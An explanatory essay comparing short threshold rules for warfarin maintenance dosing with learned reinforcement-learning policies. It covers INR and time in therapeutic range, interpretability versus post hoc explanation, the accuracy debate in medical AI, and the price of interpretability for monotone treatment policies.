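# Simple dosing rules and learned dosing policies: explainability, patient history and performance in medical decisions

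## How a dosing rule and a learned policy choose a dose

A dosing rule, or protocol, is a short written table or formula that turns a few measurements of a patient into a change of dose. A nurse can apply one by hand. A learned policy also chooses doses, but a computer creates it from the records of past or simulated patients. The policy is often a neural network, whose many thousands of numbers people can't interpret by looking at them, but it can use much more information about the patient, including months of earlier tests and doses. Clinicians could use either method for any drug whose dose they adjust repeatedly as the patient responds, such as insulin or heparin. Researchers have compared the two most directly on warfarin, an anti-clotting tablet.

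### Warfarin and its blood test

Clinicians prescribe warfarin to people who have had a clot in the leg or lung, to some who have had a heart attack, and to people with artificial heart valves or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked vessel) about fivefold. The US prescribing label, RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets, for oral use* (2023), summarises five randomised trials in 3,711 patients with atrial fibrillation. Warfarin cut the risk of stroke and other travelling clots by 60% to 86% in four trials and by 45% in the fifth, which stopped early. The label also carries a boxed warning that warfarin can cause major or fatal bleeding. The safe dose range is narrow, with a risk of clots below it and of bleeding above it.

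Warfarin also acts with a delay. It blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the liver needs to make four clotting proteins (factors II, VII, IX and X). It doesn't affect the proteins already in the blood, so a dose takes effect only as these wear out. Factor VII has a half-life of 4 to 6 hours, but factor II has one of 60 hours. According to the label, the peak effect may come only after 72 to 96 hours, and a single dose acts for 2 to 5 days, so the effects of daily doses overlap. A clinician who raises the dose on Monday and tests on Wednesday sees only part of the effect, and may overshoot if she raises the dose again based on that test.

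Warfarin has no standard dose. Typical maintenance doses run from 2 to 10 mg a day, and Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024), in *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, cite a spread of more than twentyfold between patients. Some of the spread comes from differences in CYP2C9, the gene for the liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of the drug, and VKORC1, the gene for the enzyme that the drug blocks. The label gives an expected dose of 5 to 7 mg a day for the least sensitive combinations of the two genes and 0.5 to 2 mg for the most sensitive. Even so, *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* (2017) estimates that genotype, age and body size together can predict around 50% of the variation. Clinicians have to discover the rest by giving the drug and measuring its effect.

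The right dose of warfarin changes with a patient's other drugs and diet. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the antifungal fluconazole both slow the breakdown of warfarin and strengthen its effect. The antibiotic rifampin speeds up its breakdown. Kale and spinach supply vitamin K, which weakens warfarin's effect, so clinicians ask patients to keep their diet steady.

So clinicians steer by a blood test. A laboratory adds a reagent to the patient's plasma and times how many seconds it takes to clot. Reagents differ in strength, and the laboratory corrects for this by converting the time into the International Normalized Ratio (INR):

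$$\text{INR} = \left(\frac{\text{patient's clotting time}}{\text{normal clotting time}}\right)^{\text{ISI}}$$

Here ISI measures how sensitive the particular reagent is. A healthy person who takes no anticoagulant has an INR of about 1.0, according to the medical reference work StatPearls (2026), and a higher number means slower clotting. The usual target on warfarin is 2 to 3, or 2.5 to 3.5 for patients with a mechanical mitral valve. Patients have the test daily at the start of treatment, then every one to four weeks once they are stable.

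Time in therapeutic range (TTR) is the share of days on which a patient's INR is within the target range. Because few patients are tested every day, researchers estimate the INR between tests with Rosendaal's method, which draws a straight line from one result to the next. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) used data on warfarin patients from four large trials, in which average TTR ranged from 54.8% to 61.7%. Even in these trials, where staff watched patients closely, the INR was out of range on roughly two days in five. A higher TTR is associated with a lower risk of stroke, so it is a natural measure for comparing dosing methods. However, it doesn't account for how far the INR is out of range, so a day at 1.9 counts the same as a day at 6.

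Warfarin is no longer the first choice for most people with atrial fibrillation. Guidelines now give a class one preference over warfarin to the direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), a newer group of drugs that do not need routine INR tests, as the physician Barnes explains in *Anticoagulants in AFib* (2026). But patients who stopped coming in for tests also lost contact with the people treating them (Barnes, *How DOACs Changed AFib Anticoagulation Management and Patient Follow-Up*, 2026).

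Two large groups remain on warfarin: people with mechanical heart valves, and people in places where the drug is still routine, including much of Africa. Those with mechanical valves have no alternative in tablet form. The 2025 European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines on valve disease call for lifelong treatment with warfarin or a drug of its class and rule out the DOACs. Yet the four trials behind the work of Petch and colleagues all excluded these patients, who most clearly still need the drug. Where warfarin is still routine, even a basic dosing rule may be missing. *Improving anticoagulation in sub‐Saharan Africa* (2021) found that national guidelines, except South Africa's, were vague and gave little detail on how often or by how much to adjust a dose.

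### A threshold rule, applied to one patient

Warfarin treatment has an initiation phase, in which the clinician looks for a dose that holds the INR steady, and a maintenance phase, in which she corrects that dose when the INR drifts. The term "dosing algorithm" confusingly covers both. Asiimwe, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Warfarin dosing algorithms*, counted 433 published algorithms, 86% of them for starting the drug. Most of the 433 came from linear regression, which gives a formula for calculating the dose from facts such as age, weight and genes. A maintenance rule is usually a table that lists a percentage change in dose for each range of INR values.

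Petch and colleagues took a maintenance rule of this kind as the benchmark for their learned policy, and it performed nearly as well. It derives from RE-LY, a trial of the DOAC dabigatran against warfarin. As Van Spall and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice*, describe, RE-LY gave its clinicians an algorithm with no change inside the range and changes of 10% to 15% in the weekly dose outside it. In the 2024 version the whole rule is this:

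| INR | Change to the weekly dose |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | Increase by 15% |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | Increase by 10% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | No change |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Decrease by 10% |
| 4.0 to 4.99 | Skip one day, then decrease by 10% |
| Greater than 5.00 | Stop until the INR is back in range, then decrease by 15% |

An INR of exactly 3.0 falls in two rows of the table, as does 4.0, and 5.00 falls in none. These errors are minor (3.0 is in range, so a sensible clinician would leave the dose alone). They took a minute to find by reading the table, but reading a neural network would not reveal an equivalent error.

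A hypothetical man with atrial fibrillation takes 35 mg of warfarin a week, or 5 mg a day, and comes in every four weeks.

| Visit | INR | Weekly dose before | What the rule prescribes | Weekly dose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1.7 | 35 mg | Increase by 10% | 38.5 mg |
| Day 28 | 2.4 | 38.5 mg | No change | 38.5 mg |
| Day 56 | 4.3 | 38.5 mg | Skip one day, then decrease by 10% | 34.65 mg |

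After the first visit, his new dose is 5.5 mg a day, which he can take as a 2.5 mg and a 3 mg tablet. After the third visit, the dose comes to just under 5 mg a day, so in practice he would go back to his old 5 mg tablet.

His TTR is the share of days his INR is in range, assuming it changes in a straight line between visits. Over the first 28 days, his INR rises from 1.7 to 2.4 and crosses 2.0 on day 12, which leaves 16 days in range. Over the next 28 days, it rises from 2.4 to 4.3 and crosses 3.0 after nearly 9 days. He is therefore in range for about 25 of the 56 days, or 44%.

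The rule has put him back on the dose that gave too low an INR (1.7) eight weeks earlier. It cannot avoid this because it uses only today's INR to choose a row. Someone reading his chart would see that 38.5 mg had given a good result at the second visit and would suspect that something other than the dose had raised his INR. UC San Diego Health's *Dose Adjustments*, a guide for clinicians, tells them to ask about such causes under four headings: diet, drugs, dose (whether the patient has missed any) and disease. If he took a week of antibiotics that interact with warfarin, the cut is a mistake because the old dose will soon be right again. But the cut is right, and may even be too small, if he has started taking amiodarone long term. His earlier INRs and doses cannot show which of these happened, so the clinician also needs to know what else he takes.

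### The same decisions as a learned policy

Both Petch and colleagues and Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues built their policies with reinforcement learning, a way to learn a series of decisions by rewarding good results over time. It breaks each decision into four parts:

- The **state** is what the policy reads about the patient before it chooses.
- The **action** is the choice, here a change of dose.
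- The **reward** is a number that scores what happened afterwards.
- The **next state** is what the policy reads at the following visit.

A policy is any mapping from states to actions. The threshold rule is therefore a policy whose state is the current INR and whose actions are the entries in the right-hand column. It has no reward because clinicians wrote it from experience and research, and no computer had to score it.

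The version by Petch and colleagues has seven actions: leave the dose unchanged, or raise or lower it by up to 10%, by 10% to 20%, or by more than 20%. Unlike the written rule, it has no option to skip a day. The reward is 1 for each day with an INR between 2 and 3 and 0 for every other day, using Rosendaal's straight lines to estimate the INR between tests. For the invented patient, the increase at the first visit earns about 16 points and leaving the dose alone at the second earns about 9.

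That second score looks unfair if antibiotics were the cause. But the data set contains 892,333 pairs of a dose and the INR that followed, so chance events like this should largely average out, unless they tend to happen to patients who differ in some way that the state leaves out.

From these scores the computer estimates a quantity $Q(s, o)$, the total future reward to expect if a patient in state $s$ gets dose change $o$ and the policy chooses well from then on. If the next visit comes after $k$ days, the standard relation is

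$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{j} r_j + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\right]$$

where $r_j$ is the reward on day $j$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant days count for less. The sum runs over days because patients come back at irregular intervals, and a change that keeps someone in range for five weeks should earn more than one that does so for five days. The finished policy simply picks the dose change with the highest $Q$. It picks only from changes that a second network judges clinicians to have made for similar patients, since the records contain no evidence about changes that nobody tried.

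The reward defines what counts as good, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the network. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues trained their policy on simulated patients, using a penalty that grows with the square of the INR's distance from the middle of the range. Leaving aside an extra weight on later days, the daily penalty is $4(2.5 - \text{INR})^2$. An INR of 3.1 gets a penalty of 1.44 and an INR of 5 gets 25, whereas both earn zero under the rule of one point per day in range. Neither reward distinguishes a risk of stroke from a risk of bleeding, since an INR of 1.5 scores the same as an INR of 3.5 in both.

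What goes into the state is a separate design choice, and each team tried a short version and a long one.

| Information | Threshold rule | Petch and colleagues, short | Petch and colleagues, long | Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues, short | Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current INR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Previous INR | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last dose | Only to work out the new one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
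| Age | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other drugs | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Genotype | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The long version from Petch and colleagues also uses sex, weight, region, smoking and several diagnoses. They left out the genetic data they had for some patients because clinics in poorer countries would rarely have it. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues describe a policy that uses 31 variables to dose hospital patients after valve surgery. Still, the table has no column for diet, missed tablets or a recent fever, which are most of what the San Diego guide tells clinicians to ask about. A policy may therefore lack the fact that explains a patient's current INR.

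### Interpretable and explainable

An interpretable model is itself simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each recommendation. The threshold rule is interpretable because anyone can trace how the INR determines the dose. But the rule includes no reason for increasing the dose by 10% rather than 12%, and Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues call the INR cut-offs in two common protocols arbitrary. Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues consider it debatable whether a nonlinear regression formula is interpretable, even though every term is visible.

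A post hoc explanation describes how an opaque model reached a decision, and is produced after the decision is made. If a network recommends a 20% dose increase, the explanation might rank the network's inputs by importance, with the current INR first and the last dose second. That ranking could be wrong, or it could be accurate but leave out an odd interaction between age and weight that changed the recommendation. The clinician could not tell from the ranking alone. A readable rule avoids this problem because the clinician can read the rule that sets the dose.

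Authors use "explainable" in both senses. Petch and colleagues call the threshold rule interpretable and reserve "explainable" for techniques applied to black boxes such as their own network. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues describe explainable methods as ones that "replace or unravel the black box", which covers both senses, and acknowledge that the definitions are contested.

They trained a network, fitted a small decision tree to its choices (an example of distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complex one), and ended with a table of three rows. They chose the term "explainable" because the table came after the network. But the table is an interpretable policy if a clinic discards the network and doses by the table. If the clinic keeps using the network to set doses, the table is a post hoc explanation and will sometimes disagree with the dose the patient gets. So when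 a system is described as explainable, it is worth checking whether the original model or its simpler imitation sets the dose.

### Form and information

The complexity of a dosing method and the amount of patient information it uses can vary independently, but studies of dosing, and people who cite them, often confuse the two. For example, the genotype table on the warfarin label is very simple but uses two genes that most clinics never test, while the short version of the network from Petch and colleagues is opaque even though it takes only INRs and doses as inputs.

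When a study compares the threshold rule with a twenty-input network, both the form of the policy and the information it uses change, so either could explain a difference in results. Petch and colleagues also compared the short network with the long one, which comes much closer to isolating the effect of the information. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues went from a network to a three-row table, which again changes both form and information. Their network uses the current INR, the previous INR, the last dose and how long the patient took it, while the table uses only the current INR. If the table does worse, the reason may be that it has only three rows or that it lacks the other three inputs.

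## The arguments for rules that clinicians can read, and the replies

A clinician who doses warfarin from a short table can give several reasons for keeping it. She can check it against what she knows of the drug before any patient takes a dose from it. She can apply it without software, teach it to a new nurse in an afternoon and audit whether staff follow it. She can override it and write down why. If a patient bleeds, she can show how she reached the dose. Some of these reasons depend only on the rule being short or familiar, though people tend to offer them all as arguments for interpretability. A long regression formula, for example, is fully open to inspection, but few people could memorise it or calculate a dose from it by hand during a clinic.

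| Reason to prefer a short rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Checking it against pharmacology before use | Interpretability |
| Applying it without software | Brevity |
| Teaching it | Brevity and familiarity |
| Auditing whether staff followed it | A record of each recommendation, which software can also keep |
| Auditing whether the rule itself is sound | Interpretability |
| Overriding it for a stated reason | Knowing which facts it uses, and how |
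| Defending a dose after harm | Interpretability, and how widely clinicians accept the rule |

### Checking a policy before anyone uses it

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the records of 15,653 intensive care stays to learn when patients with low blood pressure should get fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both or neither. They found 19 groups of similar patients whom clinicians had treated in different ways. Their policy makes its own recommendation only for those groups and otherwise follows usual practice, so a doctor can check all of it.

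The team scored the policy by off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed. The policy scored better than current practice under all three definitions of success they tried. Yet under two of the three, it recommended no treatment for the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients tended to do badly whatever doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. For another group, who had already had a lot of fluids and vasopressors and were on high levels of oxygen, the policy tended to recommend more of both. Clinicians may hold back fluid in such cases because it can get into the lungs. None of this proves the recommendations wrong, but a doctor would want to discuss them before following them, and the evaluation score did not reveal them.

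The equivalent check for warfarin is that, with everything else equal, a higher INR should never lead to a higher dose. Anyone can see whether a dosing table meets this condition. A designer can also force a neural network to meet it, so a clinic could have this one guarantee without being able to read the rest of the model.

A network that used only the current INR would be easy to inspect. Someone could run it on every INR from 1.0 to 8.0 in steps of 0.1 and list the 71 doses, which would probably reduce to a table of a few rows. The network that Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues trained has four inputs. With 20 values for each, the list would have 160,000 rows, too many for anyone to check. So a learned dosing policy is opaque partly because of how much patient information it uses, and adding patient history makes the policy harder to inspect even if the network stays small.

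Regular INR tests make this inspection less urgent for small dose changes. If a table wrongly raises the dose by 10% at an INR of 1.9, the next test will probably show the error and the clinician can correct it. But a patient with an INR of 6 who goes home on a higher dose could bleed before the next test. The recommendations for extreme INRs are therefore the most important to read in advance.

### Typing errors, familiar tables and overrides

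Short rules, besides being easier to understand, leave fewer inputs to get wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At the same error rate, a dosing policy with 20 typed inputs would have at least one wrong value at about 18% of visits, compared with about 2% for the threshold rule, which needs only the INR and the current dose. Software that reads the values directly from the patient's record would avoid most of these errors, but many of the clinics that still rely on warfarin may not have it.

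Familiarity is a weaker argument for readable rules. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues turned their policy into a dosing table partly because practitioners already know the format, which should help with training and adoption. But a bad table in the same format would be just as familiar to staff.

Overriding a rule well is hard because the clinician has to know what the rule has already taken into account. Rudin again uses the example of COMPAS, which doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for this themselves, and she suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. Suppose a patient on warfarin has just started amiodarone. The threshold rule ignores other drugs, so a clinician who uses it knows she has to allow for amiodarone herself. If she uses a network that takes other drugs as inputs, she can't tell how far it has already lowered the dose, and may count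 the drug twice if she lowers it further. A list of the inputs helps, but she also needs to know how much each one changes the dose.

The next INR will show whether the dose the clinician chose was about right, but not whether her override helped, because nobody knows what the INR would have been on the dose she rejected.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

These advantages would count for less if readable models dosed patients much worse. Rudin's central claim is that they are often just as accurate. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general law, but limits the claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables in which each quantity is meaningful on its own, unlike the pixels of an image.

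Her evidence comes from several fields. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for a black box with an explanation, and interpretable models performed just as well. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS has about the same error rates as three lines of if-then rules about age, sex and past offences.

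A computer found those three lines by searching for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when doing so corrects at least 1% of the cases. A clinic could similarly require each new row in a dosing table to raise TTR by a minimum amount.

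Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such rules to exist. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and she calls this group of good models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for a good simple rule, but it does not guarantee finding one for warfarin.

Warfarin data fit her description well, because INRs, doses and ages are all structured and meaningful. However, her main examples are single predictions, such as whether a person will be arrested or repay a loan. A dosing policy makes a series of decisions, and each dose affects the INR on which the next decision is based. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues cite a review that found no general method for using deep reinforcement learning to build interpretable policies that perform well. Frequent testing helps a simple rule, because a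 slightly wrong dose can be corrected within weeks. But a rule that doesn't use the patient's history can repeat the same mistake at every visit.

*Stop comparing spells* (2026) agrees with Rudin and argues that black boxes are so common because researchers lack the time and money for interpretable solutions, which need more knowledge of physiology and more careful mathematics. A simulation study of warfarin dosing offers some support for this. In *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, Augustin, Lambert and colleagues (2023) compared deep reinforcement learning with a model made of pharmacological equations, which describe how the body handles the drug and how the drug affects clotting. The simulated patients had a median TTR of 74% with the equations and 68% with deep reinforcement learning. The test probably favoured the equations, because pharmacological equations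 had also generated the patients. A pharmacologist can interpret such a model, but nobody can apply it by hand, so it has few of the advantages of a short table.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. Floridi and the philosopher Alex John London come up repeatedly as figureheads of the opposing sides. Floridi holds that explanation is necessary, while London puts accuracy first and argues that only this fits with evidence-based medicine.

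The argument for putting accuracy first is that if medicine accepts a drug because it works in trials, it should accept a computer's recommendations on the same basis. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory false. Insisting on a model that people can follow may therefore leave patients with worse treatment. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this position the Validation View, as opposed to the Explanation View.

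The argument is most convincing where nobody understands the biology. Warfarin is a partial exception because its effect is known to be delayed, so a clinician can reject a rule that raises the dose again after two days. But she still has to rely on results to judge the size of each dose change, as she does with lithium.

Readability also carries a risk, because a person who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes. Suppose a readable dosing formula gives lower doses to patients in one region. The reason might be genes, diet or the habits of the local clinics. A clinician who lowered a patient's dose because he had just moved there would be misusing the formula. She would not have been tempted to do this with a model she couldn't read.

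Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers can both test a model and understand it. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary clinics. Understanding a model lets developers reject one that makes no clinical sense before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also think that drugs are the wrong comparison for AI. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. AI calls for the same care, since it can fail in ways such as becoming less reliable when its input data change. This could happen to a warfarin policy trained on trial patients who had frequent tests and then used in a clinic that tests every two months.

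The comparison with drugs also depends on someone having done the trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that most AI medical devices had reached the US market through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually with no clinical trial. Both they and London's side of the debate want more trials, at least for riskier devices.

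Repeated dosing helps the case for accuracy in one respect, because a clinic could notice fairly soon if a policy did badly. With warfarin, INR tests show within weeks whether a patient is in range, whereas a doctor can't tell from one patient whether a drug is preventing strokes. But the INR is only a stand-in for the strokes and bleeds that patients care about. Petch and colleagues therefore looked at a combined measure of strokes, other travelling clots and major bleeds as well as TTR. These events are rare, so a clinic with a few hundred patients would see too few to judge a policy.

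### Explanations that reassure without being faithful

A common compromise is to use a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation. Rudin criticises this approach, as do Babic and colleagues and *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021).

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than a black-box model must be wrong about the model in some cases, because an explanation that matched it in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it for one patient in ten, and the clinician doesn't know which patients those are.

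An explanation can predict a model's output every time and still give the wrong reason for it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. The same could easily happen with warfarin, where an explanation might attribute a dose to the patient's weight when the network had based it on sex.

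Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because the user feels she understands the model better but doesn't. They add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that explanations can make it harder to trace a mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) repeats these criticisms and warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell good output from bad.

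According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not make decisions about an individual patient, because the user often can't judge whether an explanation is sensible in a particular case and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If software highlights part of a scan, the doctor can see that it shows a kidney but can't know what the network detected there. If it highlights a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it should matter. Warfarin policies use measurements like this, so their explanations are easier to assess. But the explanations may still misrepresent how the policy chose the dose, and doctors may find a wrong explanation easier to believe when it uses familiar terms.

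Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) defend post hoc explanations more broadly in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on them anyway. Scientists learn from simplified models they know are false. An explanation can likewise be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change with a different input. Some experiments have found that explanations help people make such predictions or better decisions.

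In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness, using the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for selfish reasons and blames the budget. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but he would still reject it if money became available. A reason that didn't produce a decision is therefore a poor guide to later decisions. This matters a great deal in repeated dosing, where the clinician uses the same policy every few weeks. If the policy raised a dose and the explanation was a low INR, she will expect another increase the next time the INR is low. If the dose doesn't go up, she learns that the explanation left something out. A clinic with many patients could collect such cases and test the explanations against them, which would be much harder for a decision that each patient faces only once.

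Babic and colleagues suggest letting users run the model with different inputs. A clinician could change the INR from 2.9 to 3.1, or remove amiodarone from the list of drugs, and see whether the recommendation changes. The results come from the model itself, so they accurately show what it recommends, but only for the cases the clinician thinks to try.

### What the authors disagree about

These criticisms of post hoc explanation don't apply to a table that sets the dose itself. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are not their main target, and agree that mistakes in such models are generally easier to trace. They also expect simple models to do about as well as complex ones on structured data from relatively few patient records. Dosing warfarin from a handful of INRs seems to fit that description. Citing their paper against the threshold rule would therefore be a mistake.

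They disagree with Rudin about images, genetic sequences and heart tracings, where they expect black boxes to be more accurate and would use them without an explanation as long as tests show that they work. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but allows that one could exist. The ban she tentatively suggests would apply only where an interpretable model performs as well. Someone who puts accuracy first could accept such a ban, because it would not reduce accuracy.

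Much of the dispute is therefore about how often black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models, and by how much. Part of the rest is about who should have to find out. Rudin would put that burden on the seller. Her milder proposal would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Babic and colleagues make an exception on grounds of fairness. If a model is used to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate one so that everyone can know the procedure in advance. Warfarin dosing doesn't ration anything, so this exception gives no reason to accept a worse dosing rule.

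### After a patient is harmed

The healthcare professionals interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), a UK study, recognised that complex models could be more accurate. But they worried about how to justify a treatment to a patient, or defend it in a legal dispute, if they didn't understand the model's output.

Repeated dosing leaves an unusually good record for an investigation, with a dated series of INRs and doses. If the clinic has kept the version of the software it was using, an investigator can run the network again on the same inputs and confirm what it recommended, but still can't say why it recommended that dose. With the threshold rule, the investigator can point to the row that applied and see whether the clinician followed it. Following the rule may not be enough to defend the clinician, who could still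 have ignored an antibiotic that the patient had mentioned.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) proposes that opaque systems can be acceptable, but that the greater the clinical risk, the more a hospital should be able to audit, explain and contest their recommendations. A clinic could apply this within a single warfarin policy by letting a well-tested network adjust the dose by up to 10% while the INR is between 1.5 and 4, where the next test will catch most mistakes, and using a written rule outside that range.

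## Theory: what a simpler rule can cost and when more information is worth little

Rudin and her critics disagree about how much accuracy a readable rule gives up. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, define this loss for policies that treat patients over many years. Let $J^{\pi}(\alpha)$ be the total benefit to expect from policy $\pi$ when $\alpha$ is the mix of patients at the start. For a class of interpretable policies $\Pi_I$, the price of interpretability is

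$$\text{PI}(\Pi_I) = J^{\pi^*}(\alpha) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J^{\pi}(\alpha)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy of any kind. The price has the same units as the benefit, which for warfarin could be days in range.

The performance lost by requiring an interpretable policy can't be negative, because the best policy of any kind is at least as good as the best interpretable one. Widening the definition of "interpretable" can't increase the loss, since the best interpretable policy is then chosen from a larger set. A researcher could reduce the loss to zero by calling every policy interpretable, so we can't conclude much from a small loss until we know which policies count as interpretable.

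The formula compares the best policy of each kind. A clinic with a badly tuned table may lose far more than the price, and could recover most of that loss by changing its numbers. In Garcia and colleagues' model, both policies also use the same facts about the patient, so their price measures the loss due to a policy's form and leaves out any loss from ignoring the patient's history.

### Rules that never treat sicker patients less

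Garcia and colleagues define interpretability by whether a policy makes clinical sense, and length doesn't come into it. They rank patient states $s$ by severity and treatments by intensity, and call a policy monotone if a sicker patient never gets less treatment:

$$\pi(s) \le \pi(s') \quad \text{whenever} \quad s \le s'$$

The warfarin threshold rule has this property in reverse, since a higher INR never leads to a larger dose. With $S$ states and $A$ treatments, there are $A^S$ possible policies, but only $\binom{S+A-1}{A-1}$ are monotone. For a table with six INR ranges and seven possible dose changes, 924 of the 117,649 policies are monotone, few enough for a computer to try them all.

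A monotone policy needs a complete ranking of treatments, but doctors often can't say which of two drugs is stronger. Garcia and colleagues therefore add the class-ordered monotone policy, which ranks only groups of treatments. If the groups are one drug, two drugs and so on, the policy may switch a patient from one drug to another as she gets sicker, but may not reduce her treatment from two drugs to one. As long as the groups respect the original ranking, every monotone policy is also class-ordered, so the best class-ordered policy performs at least as well as the best monotone policy.

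Unlike the unrestricted optimum, the best monotone policy depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a strong treatment gives a mildly ill patient two extra months of healthy life but takes one month away from a severely ill patient, because its side effects outweigh the little good it can still do. The unrestricted optimum gives the strong treatment only to mild patients, whatever their share. A monotone policy can't do that, so it can realistically only give the strong treatment to everyone or to no one.

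If a share $m$ of patients are mildly ill, treating everyone gains $2m - (1-m) = 3m - 1$ months per patient. This is better than treating no one only if more than a third are mildly ill. The best unrestricted rule gains $2m$, so choosing the better of treating everyone or no one loses the smaller of $2m$ and $1-m$ by comparison. This loss is largest, at two-thirds of a month, when a third of patients are mildly ill, and falls to 0.05 months when 95% are.

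An unrestricted policy can be optimized one state at a time, but in a monotone policy, improving the treatment in one state may force a worse treatment in another. The best monotone policy therefore depends on how many patients are in each state. A readable table tuned on one clinic's patients may not be the best readable table for another clinic, even if patients in the same state respond identically in both.

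### The price in a model of blood pressure treatment

Garcia and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using a simpler rule to prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure. They used 4,590 records from a national US health survey, which represent 66.5 million people aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke. Each year for ten years, the policy chooses among 196 treatments, each made up of zero to five drugs at standard dose. The model uses published estimates of risk and drug effects to calculate each patient's chances of staying healthy, having a heart attack or stroke, or dying.

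The benefit is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. The model subtracts about 0.002 for each drug to allow for its side effects.

| Policy | QALYs gained over guidelines, per 100,000 patients | Price, per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best of any kind | 3,262.01 | 0 |
| Best class-ordered monotone | 3,246.62 | 15.38 |
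| Best monotone | 3,246.46 | 15.55 |
| 2017 US guidelines | 0 | 3,262 |

Requiring the policy to be monotone reduces healthy life by about 80 minutes per person, while the gain over the guidelines is about 12 days. Doctors can read both the monotone policy and the guidelines, so the guidelines' loss in this model comes almost entirely from what they recommend.

The 12-day gain over the guidelines is probably an overestimate. Garcia and colleagues scored every policy with the same model they used to produce the optimised ones, and the guidelines weren't designed to maximise QALYs in that model. The estimated loss from using the simpler policy is more reliable, because both policies in that comparison were optimised for the model.

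One of Garcia and colleagues' example patients is a 45-year-old non-smoker with mildly raised blood pressure. In the last year of the plan, the best policy gives him one drug if he has stayed healthy and none if he has had a heart attack or stroke. Doctors would find this odd, and they might also find it odd that Zhang and colleagues' intensive care policy withheld treatment from the most severe cases. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the largest gain in the model comes from keeping healthy people healthy, and that after a heart attack or stroke the drug's side effects outweigh its benefit. The monotone policy keeps him on the drug throughout and loses less than 0.0001 QALYs compared with the best policy.

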